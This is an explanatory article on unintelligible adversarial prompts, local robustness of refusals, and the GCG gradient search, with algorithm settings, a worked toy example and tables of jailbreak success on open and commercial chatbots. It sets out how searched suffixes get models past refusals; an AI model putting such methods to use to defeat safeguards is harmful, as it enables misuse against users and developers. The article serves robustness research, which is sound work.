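# Unintelligible adversarial prompts and the local robustness of language models

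## What gibberish prompts are and what local robustness means

A gibberish prompt is a string of text that people cannot understand and that a computer search has found to produce a particular behaviour in a language model. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, published a number of harmless ones, including this:

`:::wiki henrainenska oktober!!! what Road in}}{\) Minnesota edit{{ Unity Jiri:[texte`

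A small chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, answered the string with "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States," then described the road's importance to the city's traffic. The two researchers had chosen that sentence in advance and used a program to search for a prompt that would produce it. A few pieces of the string look like hints ("Road", "Minnesota", "wiki"), but nobody would read it as a question about Hennepin Avenue. The string isn't random either, as a truly random one typically gets the reply that the question makes no sense.

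The same kind of search can produce a string that gets a chatbot to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, which is why it interests AI safety researchers. It is less clear what we can learn about the models from these strings. Small changes to a request may be enough to make a model comply instead of refusing, or safety training may never have covered text this strange. To tell these explanations apart, we need some idea of how a model comes to refuse and what counts as a small change to text.

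### Tokens, training and filters

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the token in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together. In an example from Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, apple is nearer to pear than to ballet.

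From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Every prompt, sensible or not, gives the Hennepin Avenue sentence some probability, usually a tiny one. Someone who wants a gibberish prompt searches for an $x$ that makes this probability large, and the formula has no term for whether a person could read $x$.

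Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. A model at that stage would produce "plausible internet content", as Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University told Science News, and a company wouldn't want its chatbot to write a lot of that. So the developers train it further on conversations that show the behaviour they want, and adjust it when it answers badly. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes replies that people rate highly more probable. The model learns to refuse requests at this stage. A refusal is one more learned pattern of likely next tokens, and the training doesn't delete what the model learned earlier. Experiments have to determine how far the pattern extends beyond the training examples.

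Many systems add a filter, a separate classifier that checks the prompt, the reply or both. Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways*, write the model as a function $\psi$ and the filter as a function $g$. The filter takes the prompt and reply, $(x, \psi(x))$, and returns either the reply or an empty string. A user who gets no useful reply may not know whether the model or the filter was responsible. The distinction matters for experiments because a string that changes the model's reply may not affect the filter, and vice versa.

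### Adversarial examples in images

The idea that a tiny change can overturn a network's decision comes from work on image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) started from an assumption shared by most people in the field, that a classifier that labels a picture correctly should also correctly label any picture within some small distance of it. The reasoning was that an invisible change to a photo of a bus doesn't make it a photo of something else.

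They tested this by looking for the worst change instead of a typical one. For a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ such that the classifier $f$ gives $f(x+r) = l$, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, but an approximate one was enough to make a well-known network classify several unrelated pictures as ostriches, with an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel value. They named such pictures adversarial examples.

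Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On images of handwritten digits, noise more than fifteen times as strong as the adversarial change left the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got half of them right, compared with none of the adversarial images. A model can therefore seem robust when tested with random noise and still have a failure very close to almost every input.

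In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a network's output. If part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, then moving every value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 pixel values, the sum moves 1,500 times as far as it would with 100. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like a weighted sum for a similar method to work. They moved each pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the network's error. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, this changed a network's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon".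 *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints this example, the best-known picture of the effect.

Training on adversarial examples partly helps. It cut one digit classifier's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. More than a decade later, even this "toy" version of the problem remains largely unsolved, according to *Position* (2025), which argues that the field has stalled.

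Gibberish prompts are arguably more like a second kind of failure in image classifiers. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred pictures by random mutation instead of altering a photograph. They kept whichever pictures a classifier scored highest for some object, and ended up with static and abstract patterns that it labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. These pictures were far from anything in its training data. Adding the fooling images to a digit classifier's training set under their own label did not fix this, because the researchers could breed new images that fooled the retrained network. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar failure without a search. When they gave a digit classifier pure random noise, it assigned a probability above one half to some digit 98% of the time.

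### Why text is harder

A pixel can be made slightly less blue, but a word can't be changed by a similarly small amount. For example, Science News points out that there is no word a small step from "pancake" toward "rutabaga". Embeddings can be varied continuously, but most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any token, so a continuous search will usually end at a point that nobody can type. Any usable change has to swap, add or remove a whole token.

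The image results were so striking because nobody can see the difference between the two pandas, but a changed word is visible and may matter a great deal. Adding "not" to an instruction, for example, should change the model's decision. Researchers working with images could assume that a small enough change leaves the right answer the same. For text, they have to argue this case by case.

### Defining local robustness

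Write $D(x)$ for the decision on a prompt $x$, either refuse or comply, and $N(x)$ for the set of prompts that count as close to $x$, its neighbourhood. The decision is locally robust at $x$ if

$$D(x') = D(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in N(x)$$

This standard is demanding because it applies to every neighbour. If a model refuses a request and 9,999 of its 10,000 neighbours, it still fails the standard at that request, and an attacker with a good search method may find the one exception. But the definition doesn't require the model's decision to be right, so a model that refuses everything meets the standard at every prompt.

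Compliance also needs a definition. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, treats refusal as a local boundary of this kind and sorts replies by hand into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. The middle category exists because a model can decline a request and still give part of the answer.

The rest depends on how $N(x)$ is defined. For images it is usually a ball, meaning all pictures within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. For text there are at least three candidates, which differ in whether they include gibberish.

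The simplest definition of $N(x)$ includes every text within $k$ token edits of $x$, where an edit changes, adds or deletes one token. This set grows very fast with $k$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ten-token request has about 320,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token and about 46 billion that differ in two. Most of them are nonsense, but some are sensible requests for something else.

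The image definition translates directly to text as distance between embeddings, but La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) describe a problem with this. A ball around the embedded text contains infinitely many points, almost none of which correspond to words. A model might handle every real substitution correctly and still fail the test because of a point that no user could enter. *The King is Naked* therefore also defines a discrete version, which keeps only the points in the ball that are real words. A model that is robust on the full ball is also robust on the discrete one, but the reverse is not guaranteed.

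Even the discrete version can put sentences with opposite meanings in the same ball. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings can be close together, and a model that must give the same verdict on "the movie was good" and "the movie was bad" will get one of them wrong. Both balls also fix the number of words, so neither contains a request with twenty tokens added at the end, however large $\epsilon$ is, unless one first pads the request with blanks and lets them change.

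La Malfa and Kwiatkowska would rather define closeness by meaning. Someone who calls a film good might equally have called it "an enjoyable thriller", and swapping words one at a time for their near neighbours is unlikely ever to get there. Their alternative uses linguistic rules, each of which turns a text into a set of variants that still make sense for the task. A model is robust to a rule if its average performance on the variants falls no more than a small amount $\tau$ below its performance $p$ on the task:

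$$\mathbb{E}[p'] \geq p - \tau$$

Here $p'$ is the performance on the variants. This differs from requiring a constant decision. For example, the negation rule turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", and the model passes by changing its verdict. Similarly, a model should still refuse a reworded version of a request it refused, but it should probably answer a version that asks how to prevent the harm.

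A model that passes one of these tests may fail another. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small networks that classify film reviews to be robust on embedding balls. On reviews that mix praise and criticism, one type of network dropped from 47% accuracy to 29%. Another type rose from 48% to 54%, with a lot of variation between runs, so the training isn't always harmful, but it doesn't reliably help with meaning. These networks were tiny by today's standards and the numbers won't carry over to larger models, but the definitions don't depend on size.

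### Two readings of gibberish prompts

Goldstein and colleagues sort attacks on safety training into families, and write that unintelligible prompts "usually exploit a model's lack of local robustness". They describe an attacker who starts with a malicious prompt that the model blocks, then refines it until the model treats the instructions as safe. They make the claim about local robustness in passing, citing earlier attacks but reporting no measurements of their own.

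Cherepanova and Zou, by contrast, suggest that gibberish reveals a "lack of alignment for out-of-distribution prompts", meaning prompts unlike the data used in a model's training or its safety training. They base this on experiments in which gibberish could steer models into toxic sentences at least as easily as into the opening lines of Wikipedia articles. On this view, a gibberish prompt works because it is far from anything the safety training covered, and it hardly matters which request, if any, the prompt started from.

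Part of the disagreement over whether gibberish suffixes reveal a failure of local robustness is about the word "local". When a twenty-token gibberish suffix is added to a ten-token request, two-thirds of the resulting text is new. There are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of that length, and finding one that flips the model's decision is very little evidence about what happens when someone changes a word or two. The failure is therefore hardly local if distance is measured by the number of edits. But the two texts are close in meaning, since a person would most likely read the request and ignore the gibberish, and by that measure a model that refuses one and answers the other has failed a reasonable test of local robustness.

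The Hennepin Avenue string is harder to treat as a failure of local robustness. The search that found it started from a row of exclamation marks and involved no refused request, so there is no $x$ whose neighbourhood one could inspect. The string relates to ordinary prompts as the static-like images evolved by Nguyen and colleagues relate to photographs. If a string like that made a model write something it normally refuses to write, it would be evidence of a gap in what safety training covers, but it's difficult to see how it could be evidence about small edits.

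The two readings also lead to different predictions. If refusals are locally fragile, someone searching for bad cases should be able to flip a fair number of them with small, ordinary edits, such as a swapped synonym or a stray comma. If the problem is unfamiliar text, refusals should survive edits that leave the request looking normal, but become less reliable as the text gets stranger. Both could be true of the same model, and the balance may differ between models.

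When Cherepanova and Zou removed or replaced a single token in gibberish prompts that worked, over 70% of them stopped working. Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial images occupied small pockets that random sampling would rarely hit, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that they fill broad regions, provided one moves in the right direction. Working gibberish prompts look more like the small pockets, so slightly scrambling a suspicious prompt will often disarm it. This fragility concerns the neighbourhood around the gibberish, and doesn't show whether a plainly worded request that a model refuses has neighbours it would comply with. Testing that requires starting from the refused request and varying it. Heverin did this with 25 variations of each refused prompt, for instance by recasting it as a hypothetical, which keeps the variants close in meaning even where many of the tokens change.

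## How a gibberish prompt is found by search

The program that found the Hennepin Avenue prompt changed one token in each of a thousand rounds, picking the change that made the sentence about the road most likely. It ran greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the method that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. (This is Andy Zou. Cherepanova's co-author is James Zou.) Such a program needs a score to lower and a way to choose the next change without trying them all, but it doesn't need a theory of why a prompt works.

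### The size of the problem

The score is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target text. For a prompt $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and a target $y$,

$$L(x) = -\log p(y \mid x) $$

With natural logarithms, a loss of 4.6 means the target has a 1% chance, a loss of 0.1 means about 90%, and a loss of 0 means certainty. Once the loss falls below 0.69, the whole target has a probability above one half. Each of its tokens must then also be above one half, so a model that always picks the most likely next token will write the target word for word.

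The program searches for the $m$ tokens that make $L(x)$ as small as possible. When the gibberish is a suffix to a request, it changes only the suffix.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, point out that a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^m$ prompts of length $m$, far too many to try. For 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, this is the $10^{90}$ mentioned earlier. Improving a prompt one token at a time is more realistic, but each step still has $20 \times 32{,}000 = 640{,}000$ possible changes. Testing them all to find the best one would take 640,000 runs of the model per step, or 320 million runs over 500 steps.

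### The gradient shortcut

A gradient lists the rate at which the loss would change if each input number changed by a tiny amount. A single backward pass, a calculation that runs through the network in reverse, computes all of these rates. Tokens are a problem for this because each one enters the model as a row number in a table of embeddings, and a row number can't change by a tiny amount.

The usual way around this is to write each token as a one-hot vector, a list of $V$ numbers with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding table gives the same row as looking up the token, so the model's output doesn't change. But the numbers in the vector can vary continuously, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them.

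Call that gradient $g_i$ for position $i$. It has one entry, $g_i[v]$, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Replacing the current token $x_i$ with $v$ moves the 1 from one place to another, which changes the one-hot vector by $e_v - e_{x_i}$. If the loss were a straight slope, the new loss would be

$$L(x_{i \to v}) \approx L(x) + g_i \cdot (e_v - e_{x_i}) = L(x) + g_i[v] - g_i[x_i]$$

The last term is the same for every replacement at a given position, so the program can rank replacements there by $g_i[v]$ alone, most negative first. One forward pass and one backward pass give estimates for all 640,000 changes.

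The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the loss only very close to the current prompt. A swap replaces one token entirely with another, and the loss can curve a great deal between the two. The points in between are mixtures, such as nine-tenths of one token and one-tenth of the other, which never occur in real text.

*Faster-GCG* (2024) compares the gradient's ranking of swaps with their ranking by true loss. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the two rankings scored 0.044. Penalising tokens for their distance from the token they would replace raised the score to 0.285. This fits the explanation above, since a straight-line estimate should be more accurate over a shorter distance.

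Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found slightly more encouraging results. They searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Their score was therefore the strength of the feature rather than the probability of a target text, but the gradient estimate works in the same way. Among the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, the swaps that helped were spread almost evenly across the ranks, although the ones that helped most were more common near the top. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, more of the helpful ones had good ranks. The gradient estimate was also too low for many useful punctuation and formatting tokens.

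So the gradient seems good enough to rule out much of the vocabulary, but far too noisy to identify the best token. GCG uses it only to make a shortlist, then runs the model on candidates from that list to get their exact losses.

### One run of GCG, step by step

The numbers below are the settings that Zou and colleagues published.

1. Start with 20 placeholder tokens, usually exclamation marks.
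2. Run the model forward and backward once to get the gradient at all 20 positions.
3. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
4. Draw 512 swaps at random, each time choosing a position and then a token from its shortlist. Run the model on each of the resulting prompts to get its exact loss.
5. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and go back to step 2. Stop after 500 rounds.

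A whole run evaluates 256,000 prompts, fewer than half as many as a single brute-force step would. But each round tests only a tenth of a shortlist that is itself unreliable, so it can easily miss the best swap.

As published, the algorithm makes the best swap in the batch even if every candidate is worse than the current prompt. The loss can therefore go up, and the last prompt of a run isn't always the best.

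The same loop can be used to search for one prompt that works for several requests or on several models. Zou and colleagues add up the losses and gradients across the requests or models before choosing a swap. Adding gradients across models works only if the models share a vocabulary. Duan and colleagues avoid this restriction by generating candidates from each model separately, turning them back into text, and scoring every candidate on every model.

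### A worked example

Real models are too large to work through by hand, so this example uses an invented one. The five tokens in its vocabulary are "!", "the", "cloud", "sky" and "blue". The prompt has three tokens, and the target is the word "blue".

Each token has an embedding $a$ that consists of one number: 0 for "!", −1 for "the", 0.5 for "cloud", 0.8 for "sky" and 2.2 for "blue". The model combines the three embeddings into $h = a_1 + 3a_2 - a_3$, and the loss is

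$$L = 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h - 3)^2$$

The search starts from "! ! !", where $h = 0$ and the loss is 4.6, so the target has a 1% chance. The slope of the loss with respect to $h$ is $h - 3$, which is −3 here. The gradient entry for a token is therefore −3 times the weight of its position (1, 3 or −1) times the token's embedding. The entry for "!" is 0, so the estimated loss after a swap is 4.6 plus the new token's entry.

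| New token | Position 1: estimated | Position 1: true | Position 2: estimated | Position 2: true | Position 3: estimated | Position 3: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 7.60 | 8.10 | 13.60 | 18.10 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| cloud | 3.10 | 3.23 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 6.10 | 6.23 |
| sky | 2.20 | 2.52 | −2.60 | 0.28 | 7.00 | 7.32 |
| blue | −2.00 | 0.42 | −15.20 | 6.58 | 11.20 | 13.62 |

According to the estimates, the best swap by a wide margin is "blue" in position 2, with a loss of −15.2. A loss below 0 is impossible because no probability is greater than 1. The true loss after this swap is 6.58, which is higher than at the start. The slope gave the right direction, but the swap went well past the bottom of the curve.

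Suppose GCG shortlists two tokens per position and draws four candidates. The shortlist for each of positions 1 and 2 is "blue" and "sky". For position 3 it is "the" and the "!" that is already there, so one of the six swaps changes nothing. Suppose GCG draws "blue" and "sky" in position 1, "blue" in position 2 and "the" in position 3. Their true losses are 0.42, 2.52, 6.58 and 2.10, so GCG keeps the first swap. The prompt becomes "blue ! !", and the chance of the target rises from 1% to about 66%. The best swap, "sky" in position 2, was on the shortlist but was not drawn.

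A second round can then put "the" in position 3, which lowers the loss to 0.12 and raises the chance of the target to 89%. Even with only five words to choose from, the search has produced a prompt that nobody would write, "blue ! the".

### From HotFlip to GCG

The one-hot trick for text goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). The paper used it against a small classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. To make the classifier wrong, it searched for changes that raised the loss on the right answer. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label for a story about Soweto's 100th birthday from "World" at 57% confidence to "Science and Technology" at 95%.

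HotFlip chooses changes by their estimated effect on the loss, without computing the exact loss. To compensate, it uses beam search, keeping the ten most promising versions of the text at each step instead of one. By changing at most 10% of the characters, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than nine stories in ten. People classified the altered stories almost as accurately as the originals.

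These are failures of local robustness in a strict sense, because each altered story is only a few letters away from a real one. Swapping whole words was much less effective. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only one or two swaps that were likely to preserve the meaning, they could make a film-review classifier err on just 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same idea for a benign purpose, to find out what a language model had already learned without training it further. It searched for words that would get the model to do a task. For judging film reviews, the best prompt it found added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review and let the model fill in the next word. With this prompt, RoBERTa, a model with 355 million parameters, classified 91% of reviews correctly, compared with 85% for a sensible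 prompt written by the researchers.

AutoPrompt added the exact check. It picks one position, uses the gradient to shortlist tokens for it, and runs the model with each shortlisted token before choosing one. In the worked example, this would have avoided the bad swap in position 2.

The main difference between GCG and AutoPrompt is that GCG compares swaps at all positions in the same round. Zou and colleagues tested both methods, with the same number of candidates per round, on 100 short texts that a safety-trained model normally won't write. GCG got Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, to write 88 of them exactly, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt. The worked example suggests why, since if AutoPrompt had picked position 3, it could not have brought the loss below 2.10, however many tokens it tried there.

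*GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a related search for tokens that models handle abnormally, lists another difference. AutoPrompt computes its gradient with respect to the embedding, while HotFlip and GCG use the one-hot vector. This shouldn't affect how tokens are ranked, because looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying the one-hot vector by a fixed table. By the chain rule, both calculations therefore give each token the same score.

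HotFlip makes a limited number of edits to a real text, while AutoPrompt and GCG start from a row of placeholders and limit only its length. This difference matters more for local robustness, because the successful prompts that AutoPrompt and GCG find need not be close to anything a person would type.

### Other ways to search

GCG replaces one token with another. Methods based on continuous relaxation instead let each position hold a blend of tokens, say 60% "sky" and 40% "blue", and adjust the percentages by ordinary gradient descent. They eventually have to turn each blend back into a single token, and the loss may rise sharply when they do. Zou and colleagues tried two such methods, PEZ and GBDA, on the same 100 texts, and neither got Vicuna-7B to write any of them.

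More recent work has revived continuous relaxation. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI coding agents a library of 33 published search methods and had them write better ones. One harmless test was to find a 15-token prompt that makes a model output 10 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The best program from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 combined a continuous relaxation called ADC with another method's way of rescaling gradients. On new targets for Qwen 2.5 7B, it reached an average loss of 0.26. With the same computation, the strongest published method, a descendant of GCG, reached 4.02, or 2.45 after its settings were tuned automatically.

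This test also shows that a search can fail even when a working prompt exists. A 15-token prompt has room to copy out a 10-token target and ask the model to repeat it, so a working prompt is known to exist. An agent running GPT-5.5 came close to this idea within eight attempts by starting its search from the target itself. The researchers told it to stop doing so because they wanted better search methods. The older methods' high losses were therefore due to the search and not to any resistance in the model. Similarly, when GCG fails to get past a refusal, the search may just have got stuck.

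Some methods don't use gradients. The simplest is random search on output probabilities. A program changes a token or two at random, checks the new probability of the target, and keeps the change if the probability went up. This works without access to the model's weights, as long as the model's owner reveals the probabilities, but most of the queries test changes that don't help. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared HotFlip with a program that tried random character changes, and found HotFlip much more damaging.

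Beam search can also work without gradients. BEAST, a method from 2024, builds a prompt from left to right, samples each new token from the model's predictions, and keeps the versions with the lowest loss. When Cardoso and colleagues compared it with GCG on 486 internal features, GCG found the stronger prompt for 56% of them, a fairly small advantage given that it uses gradients and BEAST doesn't. GCG did better on features in the model's early layers and BEAST on those in the last layers, so the two methods seem to get stuck in different local minima. ADAPT, which starts with a beam search and then makes GCG-style swaps, beat GCG on 70% of the features.

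Another approach is to train a second language model to write the gibberish. Training takes a lot of compute, but each new prompt then takes little more than one run of that model. The drawback is that its prompts will probably resemble those that worked during training, whereas GCG runs a new search each time and can find prompts unlike earlier ones.

### Cost and speed

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that skips the backward pass and predicts the gradient from the model's internal state during the forward pass. The prediction doesn't have to be accurate, because the method still uses exact losses to choose each swap. But the published GCG settings require 512 candidate evaluations for every backward pass, so skipping the backward pass can save only a small part of the computation unless the number of candidates is also reduced.

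More accurate estimates can reduce the computation a search needs. According to *GlitchMiner*, AutoPrompt and GCG both need large batches to compensate for inaccurate gradients, and a search that looks only at tokens close to the current one can use smaller batches. Screening the candidates on a much smaller model first can also reduce the computation. One agent in *Claudini* started with only GCG and an internet connection and found this method online. It downloaded a model with half a billion parameters to screen candidates for one with seven billion.

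How long a run takes depends heavily on the model and the settings. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per run on a single graphics card, but they used ten-token prompts, a model of two billion parameters and small batches of candidates. Long texts are still a problem. Duan and colleagues wanted gibberish versions of 1,000 instructions, but many of the instructions were too long for the search, so they first used GPT-4 to shorten them.

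One run of GCG is often not enough. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated it from the same starting prompt, the results typically differed between runs by about 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. This happens because GCG makes random draws and never undoes a bad swap, so it can end up at a prompt that no single swap improves. The result also depends on the starting prompt, and one written by a language model beat a string of random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

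The programs in *Claudini* show how much the published methods could still be improved. All of them were limited to the same $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per target. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, that is enough to run a seven-billion-parameter model on 25 tokens roughly 280,000 times, about as many times as one full GCG attack does. The agents got their gains mostly by combining existing tricks and tuning the settings, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm. So attack success rates from 2023 are better read as a lower limit on what a search could find in those models.

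### Why the result is unreadable

The loss does not reward fluency, so a string like "Minnesota edit{{ Unity" is not penalized for being ungrammatical. GCG can also use the whole vocabulary, including word fragments, foreign scripts and bits of computer code.

Readable prompts are extremely rare among all possible prompts. If about 50 tokens would continue the text sensibly at each of 20 positions, then about $10^{34}$ of the $10^{90}$ possible prompts are readable, or one in $10^{56}$. Changing one token at a time makes readable prompts even harder to reach, because improving a sentence while keeping it grammatical usually requires changing several words together. Nothing in GCG favors grammatical prompts during the search.

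A program can make fluency count by adding a penalty for prompts that are unlikely as text:

$$L_\lambda(x) = L(x) - \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes the search toward ordinary prose. This can't lower the best achievable loss, since the best prompt was already available without the penalty. But it might help in practice if searches get stuck in gibberish and fluent text helps them escape. Cardoso and colleagues tested this with their own score and four values of $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 9. Higher values gave weaker prompts. Three people also rated how easily they could see what a prompt had in common with the feature's usual triggers, and their ratings showed no real improvement at $\lambda = 1$.

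The raters found GCG's stronger prompts easier to interpret, even without a penalty. Optimised gibberish often contains pieces that a person can connect with the target, like "Road" and "Minnesota" in the Hennepin Avenue prompt. The search seems to keep these pieces because they make the prompt more effective.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) got a similar result in *Prompts have evil twins*, where they used GCG to find prompts that have the same effect as a given ordinary one. Adding a fluency penalty made the search do worse on 70 of 100 prompts. Restricting the search to common English tokens made little difference, with results better slightly more often than worse. Apparently, excluding code fragments and foreign scripts barely affects how well the search does, but pushing it toward a sensible word order makes it do worse.

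## Gibberish added to refused requests

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes that make chatbots answer requests they normally refuse. They reported that a single 20-token suffix could work for most harmful requests on the model they used to find it. They also reported that suffixes found on open models worked on commercial chatbots whose weights they couldn't see. Later experiments support the first result much better than the second.

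### The AdvBench test set

The experiment used a new test set, AdvBench, which has two parts. The first is 500 harmful strings, including threats, profanity and misinformation, each between 3 and 44 tokens long. An attack on one of these succeeds only if the model writes the string word for word. The second is 500 "harmful behaviours", which are instructions on the same themes. An attack on one of these succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to follow the instruction. Deciding whether it did sometimes takes human judgement.

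The strings show how precisely a search can control what a model writes. The 100 short texts in the earlier comparison of GCG with AutoPrompt came from these strings. The instructions are closer to what someone misusing a chatbot would want, and later studies mostly use those, often a sample of 50 or 100.

### Why the search aims for "Sure, here is"

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make the model start its reply with a target text. Suppose a company had trained its chatbot to refuse requests for lasagne recipes. For the request "Give me a lasagne recipe", the target would be "Sure, here is a lasagne recipe", and the model would write the rest of the reply without a target. They didn't target a full answer because there are many ways to answer a request, and the model might more readily give a different one. A suffix tuned to one full answer also wouldn't help with other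 requests.

If $r$ is the request, $s$ the suffix, $o$ the opening and $a$ an answer that follows it, then

$$p(o, a \mid r, s) = p(o \mid r, s) \times p(a \mid r, s, o)$$

The search raises only the first factor. This is enough if the model already nearly always gives a recipe once its reply has announced one, so that the second factor is high. For example, if the second factor were 90%, raising the first from 0.1% to 95% would increase the chance of getting a recipe this way from under 0.1% to about 86%.

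The second factor does often seem to be high, plausibly because of how models learn. In ordinary text, a writer who makes an announcement like this one nearly always goes on to provide what was announced. In safety training, refusals usually come at the start of a reply, so few examples show a reply that agrees and then stops.

The target repeats the request so that the model agrees to that request and not a different one. If the target were just "Sure", the search might find a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke", and the model would say "Sure" and tell a joke.

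### One suffix for many requests

To find a suffix that works for many requests, the program starts with a single request. It adds the next one only when the current suffix works for all the earlier ones, and it limits the size of each request's gradient so that no single request dominates. Zou and colleagues did this with 25 AdvBench instructions, then tried the suffix on 100 new ones. The success rates on Vicuna-7B and the 7B chat version of Llama 2 were:

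| Test | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful strings | 88% | 57% |
| Instructions, with a separate suffix for each | 99% | 56% |
| Instructions, with one suffix for all 25 | 100% | 88% |
| The same suffix on 100 new instructions | 98% | 84% |

On Llama 2, the shared suffix did much better than the ones tailored to individual instructions. This is odd, because a suffix that works for every instruction would also have succeeded in each separate search. GCG probably missed a working suffix for many of the instructions where the separate search failed.

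The same 20-token suffix also worked on new instructions, changing the model's decision on most of the requests. This suggests a weakness that the requests share, since each request should need its own suffix if refusals failed only in small regions around particular requests.

### Transfer to commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues then searched for suffixes on several open models at once, using two sizes of Vicuna and two of Guanaco, another open chat model. They tried these suffixes on the commercial chatbots of the time with 388 new instructions:

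| Added to the instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A plain request to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One suffix, found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The suffixes clearly worked better than a plain request for the same opening. But in the bottom row, the source of most of the headline numbers, an instruction counts as a success if any one of four suffixes worked. PaLM 2 also got eight tries at each prompt because its replies varied. The exact figures are a little uncertain too, because the paper's text gives different ones from the table: 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

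GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and researchers had already found that adversarial images transfer better between a model and its copies. Claude 2's low rate may be partly due to a filter, since Anthropic's chat interface seemed to block some requests before they reached the model.

Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the open models didn't go back up. Presumably the later changes exploited quirks of the open models that other models didn't share.

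GPT-3.5 still did not comply with some instructions when a suffix was attached. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one in plain English, often just replacing a phrase with a near-synonym, and got GPT-3.5 to comply with nearly all of them. This looks like a more ordinary kind of local fragility, since GPT-3.5's decision depended on the choice of phrase. The suffix was still attached, so the exercise doesn't show how stable GPT-3.5's refusals were without it.

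### Universal across requests, but not across models

"Universal" can mean that a suffix works for many requests or that it works on many models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested both claims on 13 open models. They repeated the search with three of the model combinations from 2023 and found three suffixes for each. They reported how much the suffixes raised the success rate over the bare request, so that a model which already answered some harmful requests didn't make the suffixes look more effective.

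Transfer between models was poor. The suffixes had some effect on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes found on Llama-2-7B didn't transfer to Llama-2-13B, or the other way round. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Some of the strong transfer in 2023 was to models that were easy to jailbreak by any method. The suffixes worked nearly every time on Pythia-12B, but the model complied just as often when the prompt asked it to begin with "Sure, here's".

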